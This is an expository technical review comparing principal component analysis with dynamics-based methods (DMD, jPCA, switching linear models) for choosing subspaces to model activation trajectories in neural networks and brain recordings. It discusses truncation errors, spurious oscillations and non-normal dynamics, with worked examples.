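# Choosing a subspace for activation trajectories by variance or by dynamics

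## Activation trajectories, variance and prediction

An activation trajectory is the path that a neural network's internal activity follows while the network runs. Each unit in the network outputs a number, called its activation. Together, the activations at one moment form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 such activations at each position of a text. As the activations change, the point moves and traces a trajectory. Neuroscientists describe brain activity the same way. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) describe the state of a neural population as the vector of its neurons' activity at a given moment, and that vector traces a trajectory as an animal performs a task.

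Hundreds of dimensions are too many to plot and often too many to fit a model in. Researchers therefore tend to project the trajectory onto a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, and model the motion there. A few directions are often enough. Clark, Livezey and Bouchard (2019) put the number of relevant dimensions at about ten for recordings of hundreds of neurons during simple behaviours (*Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis*). The most familiar method for choosing directions, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps those along which the activity varies most. Other methods keep directions along which the activity changes slowly, predicts future activity or drives later activity.

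Variance depends only on where the points of a trajectory lie, not on the order in which the network produces them. Since dynamics depend on that order, the few directions with the most variance may not be the best ones to keep for modeling how the activity evolves.

### What can play the part of time

Recurrent neural networks have the most natural time steps. At each step, the network combines its current state x(t) with an input u(t) to produce the next state, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). Training sets the weights inside F, and they stay fixed during a run, so the network applies the same rule at every step. Brain recordings come with clock time, which experimenters divide into short bins of perhaps 10 milliseconds.

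A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token's vector through the layers, from a "horizontal" one, which stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the text grows.

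Along the vertical axis the moving point is the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the update as

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)),

where ℓ counts the layers. The subscript on f matters, because each layer has its own weights and so the rule changes at every step. The run is also short, between 6 and about 100 layers, and Farid points out that ideas about long-run behaviour, such as attractors, need finite-time replacements here. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, adds a further complication, since a token's next vector depends on the other tokens as well as on its own. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) deals with this by freezing the vectors of all the other tokens and varying only the last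 one. That gives a separate map from each layer to the next, and each map holds for one prompt only.

The weights stay fixed across tokens, but every step brings new input. The next token comes from outside when the model is processing text that someone else wrote, and is sampled from the model's own output when it is generating. Either way, predicting the next token's activation at a layer from the current one alone leaves out information, because attention can draw on every earlier token. The full state is the whole context, as Farid notes, and it grows with each token, so the process never returns to an earlier state. A step can also span more than one token. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) takes one residual-stream vector per sentence of a model's written reasoning, at the sentence's last token.

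Some newer designs bring a transformer closer to a recurrent network. In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps as vectors instead of text. The latent reasoning method COCONUT feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting vectors as a trajectory of six steps in 768 dimensions. Looped language models go further and send the vectors through the same block of layers many times. In Huginn, the looped model that *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) examines, the block receives the same embedded text at every pass, so both the update rule and this input stay constant for a given text. The states tend to approach a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

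Looped models also show how much the sampling interval affects the trajectory. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when the looped block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it also reaches one, and these points can differ between layers. If they differ, the activity repeats a cycle when sampled once per layer, even though it is constant when sampled once per pass through the block.

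The clock also determines how much data there is. A single run of latent reasoning gives six vectors, which span at most five of the 768 dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so researchers have to pool many runs to see how activity varies in the whole space. The 8,792 maths problems that Duraipandian and colleagues drew on would give 52,752 states and 43,960 pairs of consecutive states. Fitting one rule to the pooled pairs assumes that the same rule holds across problems and steps, which is reasonable for a recurrent network but doubtful for the layers of an ordinary transformer.

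### Covariance, PCA and whitening

To project a trajectory onto k orthonormal directions, we make the directions the columns of a matrix V and compute z(t) = Vᵀx(t), where x(t) is the activation vector at time t. The k entries of z(t) are the state's coordinates in the subspace, and Vz(t) is the resulting approximation of x(t). In what follows, x(t) has its mean subtracted, and angle brackets denote an average over time steps and runs.

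Two matrices carry most of the argument. The covariance matrix

C₀ = ⟨x(t) x(t)ᵀ⟩

holds the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units off it. The lagged covariance

C₁ = ⟨x(t+1) x(t)ᵀ⟩

pairs each unit's activity with every unit's activity one step earlier. Longer lags give C₂, C₃ and so on. (Clark and colleagues put the earlier state first, so their C₁ is the transpose of this one.) C₀ is symmetric. C₁ in general is not, since unit 1 may predict unit 2 without unit 2 predicting unit 1.

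PCA uses only C₀. It factors the matrix as C₀ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are orthogonal eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues in decreasing order. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along its eigenvector. The first k eigenvectors retain as much variance as any k directions can. They also minimise the mean squared error of the reconstruction Vz(t), because that error equals the variance left out.

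Shuffling the time steps does not change any of this, because C₀ is an average over individual states and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. PCA therefore returns the same directions for the true sequence and for a random permutation of it. Clark and colleagues accordingly describe PCA as treating time steps as independent samples from a static distribution. For example, if a point moves round a circle of radius one by a fixed angle at each step, then over many steps C₀ approaches half the identity matrix and C₁ approaches half the matrix that rotates by that angle. Putting the same points in random order leaves C₀ unchanged but reduces C₁ to nearly zero, so C₁ no longer contains the rotation.

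Whitening removes variance from the comparison. It is a linear transformation y = Wx that gives every direction unit variance and leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, so that WC₀Wᵀ is the identity. PCA supplies one such matrix, W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which rotates the data onto the eigenvectors and then divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) explains that there are infinitely many other whitening matrices, because any further rotation of whitened data leaves it white.

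PCA cannot rank directions in whitened data because they all have the same variance, but the lagged covariance still distinguishes between them. In whitened coordinates it becomes WC₁Wᵀ, and its value along any direction is the correlation between activity along that direction at one step and at the next. A direction that had a hundredth of another's variance before whitening can have the higher correlation. This is why several of the methods in later sections whiten first. The drawback is that dividing by small eigenvalues magnifies directions with hardly any activity, including those that contain little besides measurement noise.

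### Linear dynamical systems

The simplest model of how a state evolves is a linear dynamical system:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t),

where A is a fixed matrix and w(t) is random noise, fresh at each step. The eigenvectors of A are patterns of activity that keep their shape from one step to the next, and the corresponding eigenvalues λ give the factor by which each pattern grows or shrinks. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a pattern loses a tenth of its size per step. Gong, Zhang and Saxena (2026), in *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, convert eigenvalues into decay times with the formula τ = −Δt / log|λ|, where Δt is the length of a step. For λ = 0.9 this gives about 9.5 steps, and for λ = 0.99 about 100. If |λ| exceeds one, the pattern grows without limit.

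Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make the activity rotate in a plane. The magnitude of the eigenvalue still sets the decay rate, while its angle in the complex plane sets how far the state rotates per step, so at 0.1 radians a full rotation takes about 63 steps. Gong and colleagues caution that when the eigenvectors of A are not orthogonal, activity can grow temporarily even if every eigenvalue is smaller than one in magnitude, and the decay times then describe only part of the response.

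The link to the two covariance matrices takes one line. Multiply the equation on the right by x(t)ᵀ and average. The noise is independent of the present state, so its term vanishes, leaving

C₁ = A C₀, and therefore A = C₁ C₀⁻¹.

The two matrices together therefore determine the dynamics, but C₀ alone does not. Once a system's statistics are steady, its covariance satisfies C₀ = A C₀ Aᵀ + Q, where Q is the covariance of the noise. If C₀ is the identity, any A that shrinks every vector is consistent with it, provided that Q = I − AAᵀ. PCA would therefore be applied to the same matrix for pure noise with no memory (A = 0), a slow decay in all directions (A = 0.99 I) and a gently damped rotation.

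Most networks also receive input. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (Shenoy and Kao, 2021) includes it as an extra term, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), where B determines the directions in which the input pushes the state. Dynamics are autonomous if they run without input and input-driven to the extent that input causes the change. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits a nonlinear rule F(z, u) exactly into an autonomous part, F(z, 0), and an input-driven part, F(z, u) − F(z, 0).

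They applied it to rats that listened to randomly timed clicks from the left and right, then turned to the side with more clicks. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in neural activity in the rats' frontal cortex and striatum. Later, the autonomous part drove most of it, and the trajectory turned in a largely orthogonal direction. A subspace that captured only the first phase would have missed much of the second.

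The experiment relied on the gaps between clicks to show how the activity changed without input. A language model running over ordinary text has no such gaps, because every token is an input. If a run of similar words keeps activity steady along some direction, a fitted A will show slow decay in that direction whether or not the model retains anything. The same confusion arises with brains, where modellers often treat a population as autonomous although it constantly receives input, as *BRAID* (2025) observes.

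### What the subspace is for

Which directions to keep depends on what the researcher wants to do with them. PCA is by construction the best linear choice for reconstructing the activation vector from a few numbers. For forecasting, a direction is worth keeping if its present value reduces uncertainty about later activity. Clark and colleagues therefore choose the subspace with the most predictive information, which is the mutual information between a window of the past and the window of the future that follows it. The researcher must also specify whether the forecast is of the coordinates inside the subspace, the full activation vector or the network's output, because a direction that barely changes is easy to forecast but may be useless for predicting anything else.

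Explaining the computation is even harder. The components with the most variance may have little to do with the task. Bayones and colleagues note that in recordings from behaving animals, they can simply reflect the progress of a trial. Components with little variance may also matter a great deal. Shenoy and Kao point out that one brain area may communicate with another along low-variance directions that the second area needs for its own computation.

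A model can reconstruct a system's hidden state well and still estimate its decay times poorly. Gong and colleagues simulated 128 channels of spike counts from a ten-dimensional system that switched between two sets of decay times, then fitted a standard model and their own. In their illustrative case, both models reconstructed the hidden state on held-out data with an R² of 0.82, but the standard model's decay times were off by 44% on average, compared with 11% for theirs.

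Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on context. One model changed A between the two contexts and kept the input directions fixed, and another did the reverse. These are rival accounts of how the brain ignores irrelevant evidence, but they fitted the recordings about equally well. Both also reproduced the trajectories in the subspace that captured most of the variance due to motion, colour and choice, so those trajectories could not show which mechanism was at work. A model that could change neither A nor the input directions did substantially worse.

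## Projecting onto principal components and then fitting dynamics

The simplest way to model an activation trajectory is to choose the subspace by variance, using PCA, and then fit dynamics inside it. Only the second step uses the order of the states.

### The procedure

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean activation vector from every state.
2. Decompose. Put the states as columns in a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition, X = UΣRᵀ. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of C₀, and the squared singular values in Σ are proportional to the variances along them.
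3. Truncate. Keep the first k columns of U, where k is the smallest number that reaches a threshold such as 90% of the variance. These columns form V.
4. Project each state to z(t) = Vᵀx(t), then find the k × k matrix M that minimises the summed squared error of z(t+1) ≈ M z(t).
5. Compute the eigenvalues of M and convert them into decay times and rotation speeds.

When the data come from many runs, each pair of states in step 4 must come from the same run, because the last state of one run does not lead to the first state of the next. Some researchers replace the variance threshold with a rule based on noise. *Nonlinear model order reduction via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2016) recommends a cut-off that Gavish and Donoho derived for singular values of noisy data.

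### Dynamic mode decomposition and its relatives

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which comes from fluid mechanics, is the standard linear version. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013) defines it through least squares: put the states in X and their successors in Y, and find the matrix A that makes the error in AX = Y smallest. For large states A is unwieldy, so the usual algorithm, which *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (2015) sets out, starts with the singular value decomposition of X, optionally truncates it to k directions and computes

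Ã = Vᵀ Y R_k Σ_k⁻¹.

This is the matrix M from step 4. The projected states are VᵀX = Σ_k R_kᵀ, and putting them into the least-squares formula gives

M = (VᵀY)(VᵀX)ᵀ [(VᵀX)(VᵀX)ᵀ]⁻¹ = VᵀY R_k Σ_k Σ_k⁻² = Ã.

The truncation in DMD is therefore a PCA step. Fluid dynamicists call it proper orthogonal decomposition and, according to *Consistent Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2019), choose it mostly because it is simple and efficient. Unlike standard PCA, the DMD algorithm does not centre the data, so the first direction can be little more than the mean activation vector.

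Each eigenvector w of Ã gives a DMD mode, a pattern of activity over all the units that is multiplied by the eigenvalue λ at each step. Projected modes, computed as Vw, lie inside the principal subspace, while exact modes, computed from Y, can extend outside it. But both kinds have the same eigenvalues, so computing exact modes does not undo the truncation.

Neuroscientists who study rotations often use a variant called jPCA. It fits the rate of change of z with a skew-symmetric matrix, which equals minus its own transpose. Its eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the fitted activity can rotate but cannot grow or decay. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* applied jPCA to neural activity during reaching movements, averaged over trials and smoothed. The three planes jPCA found were a rotation of the top six principal components, so they could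 not contain anything that PCA had discarded. The paper also compared the fit with that of an unconstrained M, which is a useful check because jPCA returns a rotation for any data.

Switching linear models are more flexible. They have several matrices M₁, …, M_K, usually each with a constant offset, and a hidden regime label that determines which matrix applies at each step. The next label depends only on the current one. Within each regime the model is as simple as DMD, but switching between regimes allows the whole trajectory to be nonlinear.

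### The case for the method

Both stages of the linear version have exact solutions that a standard library computes quickly. They need no random starting point or training run that could fail, so the same data always give the same answer. The main setting is k, the number of components kept. Reducing 2,048 activations to 40 components shrinks the transition matrix to be estimated from about 4.2 million entries to 1,600.

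Keeping high-variance directions also makes the fit less sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose each measurement adds independent noise of variance σ² to every unit. This adds σ² to each eigenvalue of C₀ but leaves C₁ unchanged, because the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next. The fit A = C₁C₀⁻¹ therefore shrinks the effect of a direction with true variance v by the factor v/(v + σ²). This reduction is about 1% when v is 100σ² and 50% when v equals σ².

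Fixing the subspace also makes different dynamics models easy to compare, because they all predict the same coordinates. If each model had its own subspace, one might have a smaller error just because the activations change little in its subspace.

### Results from language models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied a switching linear model to eight language models that reasoned in writing. They took the final-layer state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions. Forty principal components captured about half of the variance. A single linear model of the full states reached an R² of about 0.51. Its errors clustered, so they fitted a model with four regimes, which reached an R² of 0.68 on held-out trajectories.

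They also removed parts of the model one at a time. In that comparison, the full model scored 0.74, a version with one regime scored 0.58, and a version with four regimes but no projection scored 0.60. The projection improved the forecast here, presumably because 40,000 transitions are too few to fit several matrices with millions of entries each.

The paper's case study used about 3,000 reasoning trajectories from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT, each roughly 50 sentences long, with misinformation embedded in the prompts. Forty components captured about 87% of the variance in this narrower dataset. The switching model's three regimes corresponded to rejecting the false claim, being in transition and affirming it. The model forecast the next state's 40 coordinates with an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. A single linear model did much worse, with an R² of about 0.45 according to the paper's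 text but 0.33 to 0.35 according to its results table. The switching model also predicted whether the language model would end up affirming the claim, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.85. The baselines did not include the simplest forecast, that the next state will equal the current one.

The no-change forecast is hard to beat across the layers of a transformer, since each layer only adds to the existing vector. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted DMD operators to the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B. They used 100 prompts from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. For each subject, they pooled the transitions between all layers and fitted one operator of rank 100. Given the true state at one layer, the operator predicted the next with an average error of 0.184 times the length of the state. On five subjects they also tested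 the no-change forecast, which had an error of 0.245, while DMD's error was 0.190, about 22% lower.

The fit varied greatly with depth. Kayal and Dashti score each transition as one minus the squared relative error and call this the variance explained. The score was about 0.99 from layer 3 to layer 33, but −0.04 for the first transition and 0.73 for the last. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the error is relative to the length of the state and not to its spread around the mean. A no-change forecast with an error of 0.245 would score 0.94. They also tried a nonlinear version of DMD, whose best error was 0.64. That is far worse than assuming no change, which suggests that the nonlinear version suited the data badly. Its poor result is therefore only weak evidence that the layers are close to linear.

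Kayal and Dashti used the 50 strongest modes as a fingerprint of how the model processes each subject. For 72% of subjects, the most similar fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Using all 100 modes also gave 72%. Together, those 100 modes span the image of the principal subspace under the operator, regardless of the operator's individual eigenvectors. Because consecutive states are so similar, PCA alone might give nearly the same fingerprints. They acknowledge that they did not make this comparison.

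Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, compared DMD with PCA on the trajectory across tokens. They fine-tuned three language models to classify texts, then ranked the words of each text by how far they moved the hidden state along five DMD modes or five principal components. GPT-4.1 supplied a reference list of the words that mattered. The best of four DMD variants usually recovered slightly more of these words than PCA did, for example 68% against 66% for negative reviews with Llama-3.2-3B. But masking the words PCA ranked highest reduced accuracy more than masking DMD's top-ranked words in seven of nine settings. Overall, DMD added little to what PCA found.

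Duraipandian and colleagues applied PCA to COCONUT and to CODI, another latent reasoning model, which learns by imitating reasoning in words. The second component separated early reasoning steps from late ones in COCONUT, and the first component did so in CODI. COCONUT's average paths for right and wrong answers nearly overlapped. A transition model fitted in the plane of the first two components could describe how far the reasoning had progressed, but would hardly help predict whether the answer was right.

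They also ran DMD, keeping all five directions that a trajectory of six states allows. If the first five states are linearly independent, some linear map takes each one exactly to the next state. The fit then has no error even if the model's dynamics are nonlinear, so its eigenvalues need support from other evidence.

### How truncation can destroy predictability

Even if the full state determines its own future, the projected state may not. Let z be the kept coordinates and r the discarded ones. The linear system from the previous section splits into

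z(t+1) = A_zz z(t) + A_zr r(t) + noise

r(t+1) = A_rz z(t) + A_rr r(t) + noise.

If A_zr is zero, the discarded directions do not feed the kept ones, and the present z is all that is needed to forecast the next. Otherwise, substituting the second equation into the first gives

z(t+1) = A_zz z(t) + A_zr A_rz z(t−1) + A_zr A_rr r(t−1) + noise.

Now z(t−1) matters as well as z(t). Activity has left the subspace and come back a step later.

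For example, take a point that moves around a flattened circle once every 20 steps, with x₁ = 10 cos(θt), x₂ = sin(θt) and θ = 0.314. The first coordinate has 99% of the variance, so PCA keeps it and drops the second. When x₁ is zero, its next value is either 3.1 or −3.1, depending on the sign of x₂. Least squares averages over the two cases and gives M = cos θ = 0.95, which corresponds to a decay time of about 20 steps. The fitted model therefore describes a slow decay instead of the actual rotation, which never decays.

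The error grows over longer forecasts. Applying M twice gives 0.90, but the true correlation between x₁ now and two steps later is cos 2θ = 0.81. Such a mismatch suggests that one past state is not enough, though measurement noise can also cause it. In this example, adding one more past value makes the forecast exact, because x₁(t+1) = 2 cos θ · x₁(t) − x₁(t−1). This is why some methods in a later section apply PCA to windows of past states.

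Carson and Reisizadeh define projection leakage as the largest relative change in the predictable part of the motion that a small displacement outside the subspace can cause. They assume in their model that this leakage is small, but they chose 40 components based on the variance captured and the computation required, neither of which measures leakage.

In fluid dynamics, *Dynamic mode decomposition as an analysis tool for time-dependent partial differential equations* (2022) advises truncating to remove noise but warns against cutting relevant parts of the dynamics. *A Parametric and Feasibility Study for Data Sampling* (2021) reports that removing one of 19,515 dimensions made the model less stable and caused its reconstruction of the flow to diverge. Losing very little variance can therefore change the dynamics a lot, although this result may not carry over to models of neural activity,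 which are usually far smaller.

### Sinusoids that PCA creates

PCA can also make a trajectory look more orderly than it is. The steps of a random walk are independent, so the walk has no oscillations. But *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that the principal components of a long random walk are cosines if the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps.

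Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between states at different times, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix (up to a constant). In a very high-dimensional space, independent steps are almost orthogonal, so this matrix is nearly the same for every random walk of n steps, and its eigenvectors approach cosine waves. Component k follows cos(πkt/n) over time and holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore has 61% of the variance and completes half a cycle, while the second has 15% and completes a full one. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc. A 90% variance threshold would keep only six components, even if the walk was equally likely to move in any direction.

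Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the curves with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and found the same waves for walks with momentum and walks with a pull towards a central point. Economists face a similar problem with data that drift over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in such data even when the data have no common factors, and that the standard criteria for counting factors also indicate a few.

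The effect also occurs in data other than random walks. If the similarity between two states depends only on how far apart they are in time, shifting the whole sequence leaves the similarities unchanged, and the natural components of such data are waves. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems that look the same after a shift in space. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* that smooth signals, and signals that differ only by shifts in time, also produce oscillating components. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

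Small time shifts are enough. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal s(t), each with a slightly different delay τ. Neuron i then has activity

aᵢ s(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ s(t) + aᵢ τᵢ s′(t),

where aᵢ is the strength of its response. The second term adds a component that follows the derivative of the signal. Plotting a bell-shaped signal against its derivative gives a loop, so one signal with scattered delays can look like a rotation in two dimensions. This matters for jPCA in particular. Dyer and Kording cite *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* as showing that jPCA can find rotations where there are none, and *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the rotations in many recordings to waves of activity that reach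 different neurons at different times.

A good forecast does not rule out the artefact, because a slow cosine is easy to forecast. One test is to change the length of the run. The artefact's period grows in proportion to the length, while a real oscillation keeps its period. Another test is to compute the components from some runs and project other runs onto them. For independent random walks in a high-dimensional space, the cosines disappear and the components explain very little of the variance in the new runs. A smooth path shared by all the runs would pass this second test, so it is also worth running the whole procedure on simulated data with the same smoothness but no rotation.

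Shuffling the order of the states is a weaker control because it destroys smoothness along with any rotation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B through 64 sublayers and plotted each activation against its own rate of change. The activations made 10.7 rotations on average, compared with about zero after shuffling the layers. But any value that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it increases whenever its rate of change is positive. The result shows that the activations fluctuate in an ordered way across layers, but not that the layers implement a rotation.

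In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network with 512 units to move a robot arm and applied jPCA to its activity. As a stricter control, they also applied jPCA to artificial datasets with the same covariance structure. Rotations fitted the network's activity significantly better than the artificial data, so covariance structure alone could not account for them. A network without recurrent connections had much weaker rotations, although it also controlled the arm less well.

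## When high variance and predictability come apart

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) says PCA assumes that large variance indicates important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. For one class of linear systems, the most variable directions are exactly the most predictable ones. The conditions that define this class show why the two can differ in other systems.

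### When the slowest directions vary most

Consider activity that decays towards zero while random noise keeps disturbing it:

dx = −Γx dt + s dW.

Here dx is the change in the activation vector during a very short time dt, the matrix Γ sets how fast activity decays, and s dW is fresh noise with variance s² dt in every direction. The equation is the continuous-time version of the earlier linear system, with transition matrix A = exp(−ΓΔt) over a step of length Δt.

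Suppose that Γ is symmetric, so that any two units affect each other equally. Its eigenvectors, or modes, are then orthogonal. Because the noise is also equal in all directions, the activity y along each mode follows its own equation,

dy = −γy dt + s dW,

where γ is the mode's decay rate. During dt, decay removes 2γv dt from the variance v, and noise adds s² dt. The variance stops changing when the two balance, which gives

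v = s²/(2γ).

The correlation between y now and y one step later is r = exp(−γΔt). Both the variance v and r fall as γ rises, so the modes that last longest also have the most variance, and PCA finds them.

Monahan, in *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes for Ocean, Atmosphere, and Climate Dynamics*, presents this result, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Gerald North, as part of a warning about interpreting each principal component as a separate physical process, as climate scientists often do. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, argue that components and dynamical modes coincide only in special cases, and expect these cases to be rare in the atmosphere and ocean.

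### Unequal noise

If a slow mode has a correlation of 0.95 with its own value at the next step and a fast mode has a correlation of 0.2, their decay rates are 0.051 and 1.61 per step. With equal noise, the slow mode would then have 31 times the variance of the fast one.

Now suppose the noise is much stronger along the fast mode, so that the slow mode has variance 1 and the fast mode has variance 4. (This takes about 125 times as much noise variance.) If we keep one direction, PCA gives the fast mode, which has 80% of the total variance.

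Yet the fast mode's present value barely helps predict its future. Clark and colleagues show that, for Gaussian activity, the information one value carries about the next is −½ ln(1 − r²). This is 1.16 nats for the slow mode and 0.02 for the fast one (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Longer windows would not change these numbers, because each mode's past affects its future only through its present value. The slow mode also predicts more variance in absolute terms. A mode's present value accounts for r²v of its variance at the next step, which is 0.90 for the slow mode and 0.16 for the fast one.

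| | Slow mode | Fast mode, variance 4 | Fast mode, variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with next step | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Information about next step (nats) | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance predicted one step ahead | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Variance predicted two steps ahead | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Tippett and Chang (2003), in *Some theoretical considerations on predictability of linear stochastic dynamics*, derive a more general result, measuring predictability by relative error, which is the variance of the forecast error divided by the total variance. If the noise in different modes is uncorrelated, a mode with decay rate γ has relative error 1 − exp(−2γτ) after time τ, whatever the amount of noise. The slowest mode is therefore the most predictable at every horizon, but its rank in PCA depends on how much noise it receives.

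Correlated noise also makes the principal components differ from the modes. In the coordinates of the modes, the covariance between modes i and j is Q_ij/(γ_i + γ_j), where Q_ij is the covariance of their noise. If Q_ij is not zero, the principal components mix the modes. Tippett and Chang prove that such correlations can only raise the predictability of the most predictable direction. For example, if the same random number, scaled differently, disturbs two modes at each step, a suitably weighted difference between them cancels the noise. The modes' present values then predict the next value of that difference exactly, although neither mode is perfectly predictable alone.

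In nonlinear systems too, PCA can miss the important direction when another direction has higher variance. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) describes a particle that moves in two tall, side-by-side wells and occasionally hops between them. If the wells are tall enough, the first principal component is vertical, although the interesting dynamics are the horizontal hops. With the wells centred at −1 and 1, the horizontal variance is about 1, so a vertical variance of 4 would be enough to make the first component vertical.

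### Dynamics-aware goals can disagree

So far, information and predicted variance both favour the slow mode. But if the fast mode's variance rises from 4 to 25, its predicted variance at the next step is 1.00, compared with 0.90 for the slow mode, though it still carries only 0.02 nats of information. The fast mode has the higher predicted variance once its own variance exceeds 22.6.

A method that minimises the squared error in forecasting the full activation vector would now keep the fast mode. The methods in *Principal dynamical components* (2010) and *Dimensionality reduction to maximize prediction generalization capability* (2020) both minimise errors of this kind. A method that maximises correlation or information would keep the slow mode. Tippett, DelSole and colleagues describe the same choice for methods that relate two datasets in *Regression-based methods for finding coupled patterns*.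 Canonical correlation analysis maximises correlation, while redundancy analysis maximises explained variance.

The better goal depends on the use and the forecast horizon. Maximizing predicted variance makes sense if the forecast has to be accurate in the original units, for example when a researcher wants to put the predicted activations back into the network. Maximizing information makes more sense when looking for whatever the network retains from its past. Two steps ahead, the fast mode predicts only 0.04 of the variance and the slow mode predicts 0.81, so the slow mode is the better choice under both goals.

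### Rescaled units

PCA compares variances, so its result depends on the units of measurement. If we measure the fast mode in units three times as large, its variance falls from 4 to 0.44 and PCA keeps the slow mode instead. The correlations and the information stay the same. Predicted variance changes, as Tippett and Chang point out for forecast-error variance generally, so methods that maximise it are also somewhat sensitive to units.

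The scale of a neural network's activations is partly arbitrary. Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024) note in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics* that replacing the state x of a linear system with Tx, for any invertible matrix T, leaves the system's response to inputs unchanged if its matrices change to match. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different principal components.

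A common remedy is to divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation. This helps when a few units have unusually large activations. It does little when each mode is spread evenly over many units, because the units then already have similar variances.

### Non-normal dynamics

A matrix A is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, which means that it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Symmetric matrices are normal, and so are damped rotations in which the whole plane turns and shrinks uniformly. PCA still works for these rotations if the noise is equal in all directions, because their variance, s²/(2γ), depends on the decay rate γ but not on how fast they turn. PCA therefore ranks them by how slowly they decay.

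In non-normal dynamics, the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, and activity in one direction can drive activity in another. Principal components are always orthogonal, so they cannot all match the eigenvectors. Temporary effects tend to be stronger when the angle between the eigenvectors is smaller, according to *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025).

To see the consequences, let the slow direction in the two-mode example feed the fast one:

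x_fast(t+1) = 0.2 x_fast(t) + x_slow(t) + noise.

The noise and the eigenvalues, 0.95 and 0.2, are the same as before, but the angle between the eigenvectors shrinks from 90° to 37°. The variance in the fast direction rises from 4 to 5.5. The first principal component accounts for 89% of the total variance and lies between the eigenvectors, 14° from one and 23° from the other.

The slow direction still has a variance of only 1, but dropping it now hurts prediction more. The two directions together predict 1.69 of the variance in the fast direction's next value, compared with only 0.94 for the fast direction's present value alone. Without the slow direction, a forecast of the high-variance direction therefore loses 44% of the variance it could have predicted.

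Monahan and colleagues give an example in which noise enters only one direction, which drives a slower one. If the modes were orthogonal, the slow direction would have no variance. With the modes 45° apart, their formula gives the slow direction more than seven times the variance of the direction that drives it. PCA would then keep the slow direction and discard most of the one driving it. They describe a similar pattern in the Pacific Ocean, where the leading component of sea surface temperature closely resembles a mature El Niño, but the disturbances that grow into an El Niño look very different.

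Kumar and colleagues argue that cortical circuits have non-normal linearised dynamics because each neuron tends to either excite or inhibit all the neurons it connects to, a rule known as Dale's law. They compared PCA with a method that selects directions suited to feedback control, and proved that both methods select the slowest-decaying subspace when the dynamics are symmetric and the noise is equal. In simulations of 200 neurons that obeyed Dale's law, the angle between the two subspaces grew almost steadily as the dynamics became less normal.

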